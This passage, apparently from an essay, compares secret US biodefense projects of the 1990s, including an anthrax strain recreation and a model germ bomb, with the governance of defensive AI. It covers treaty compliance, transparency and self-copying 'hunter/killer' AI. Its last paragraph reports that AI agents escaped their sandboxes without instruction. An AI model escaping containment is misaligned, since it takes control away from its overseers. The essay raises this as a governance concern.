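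- **Jefferson:** The Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, which had defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. It wanted to know whether the vaccine it was giving American soldiers would work.

The anthrax project had the strongest defensive case. Miller and colleagues report that the United States had asked Russia for a sample of the strain, and that Russia repeatedly promised one but never sent it. Without a sample, the Pentagon could not test its vaccine against the strain, much as a programmer may have to trigger a flaw to prove it is real. According to Enemark, the plan was to make no more than a gram.

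Government experts disagreed about the model bomb. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the work was legal because its purpose was defensive. Others thought the purpose was irrelevant, and one official said at the time that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". Enemark considers this project the most likely of the three to have broken the treaty, but Leonard told the reporters that the secret research, as they had described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal".

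Critics also charged that outsiders could not have distinguished these projects from a weapons program. Some former Clinton administration officials said the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty for the same work. Enemark found a similar double standard a few years later. An American biodefense official summarized his center's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", which could equally describe a weapons program, while the State Department cited Chinese research on how bacteria survive in the air when it accused China of keeping an offensive program.

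Suspicion of defensive programs had some basis. Miller and colleagues note that the Soviet Union and Iraq had both built biological weapons while insisting that their work was defensive. Tucker argues that governments respond to what their rivals can do because they can't reliably judge what their rivals intend. He feared that American research would lead others to start similar programs, and that some of these would turn into weapons programs.

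The immediate reaction was milder than this argument would suggest. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* found that the disclosures drew little response from other governments, though the attacks of September 11 came a week later and may have distracted them. The episode is good evidence that defensive research can look just like weapons research, but it doesn't show that defensive research sets off an arms race.

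The usual proposal for reducing suspicion is openness. The United States had left the three projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure each other. Tucker wanted the United States to declare all of its biodefense work, without the details that would help terrorists, and to do some of the research jointly with other countries. Steinbruner's *The Protective Oversight of Highly Consequential Biological Research* goes further and proposes putting all such research under public health authorities and rules of transparency.

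But openness can conflict with security. Tucker notes that the United States tightened access to its laboratories after 2001 to prevent the theft of dangerous germs, which made it harder for outsiders to see what the laboratories were doing. Locking away a defender AI would likewise protect it from thieves but give rivals less evidence of what it is for. Tucker thinks the greatest risk of a leak comes from trusted insiders, so adding foreign observers could reduce suspicion while increasing the number of people who might steal something.

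### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The rules for germs would be hard to apply to AI. A germ bomb has no ordinary use, so a treaty can ban the design without taking away anything people need. An AI model that can hack may have learned to do so from ordinary programming, and millions of people may use it for harmless work. Governments could still ban narrower designs, such as a program built to copy itself onto computers without their owners' consent. Such a ban would cover Vermeer's digital vermin even if they were meant to stop a rogue AI.

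Quantity is also less informative for AI than for biological weapons. A ton of anthrax suggests a weapon, while a gram suggests a vaccine test. A single file is enough to make any number of copies of an AI model, so inspectors would learn little by counting files. Compute might be a better measure, because a defender that guards one company needs far fewer chips than one meant to fight across the world's networks. But a large data center, unlike a ton of anthrax, can have many innocent uses.

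Patches are easier to share than vaccines because nobody has to produce a new dose for each person, but AI is the harder case in other ways. Scientists who study a dangerous germ can keep it in the laboratory and give people only the vaccine. A defender that writes patches can be contained in much the same way, but a hunter/killer AI would have to leave the laboratory and enter other people's computers, which is more like releasing one germ to fight another.

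A germ in a sealed container can't try to escape, so other countries mainly have to worry about the people who control it. But AI agents can escape without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did from their sandboxes in July. A government with a powerful defender AI would therefore have to convince its rivals both that its intentions were peaceful and that the AI would do what it was told.
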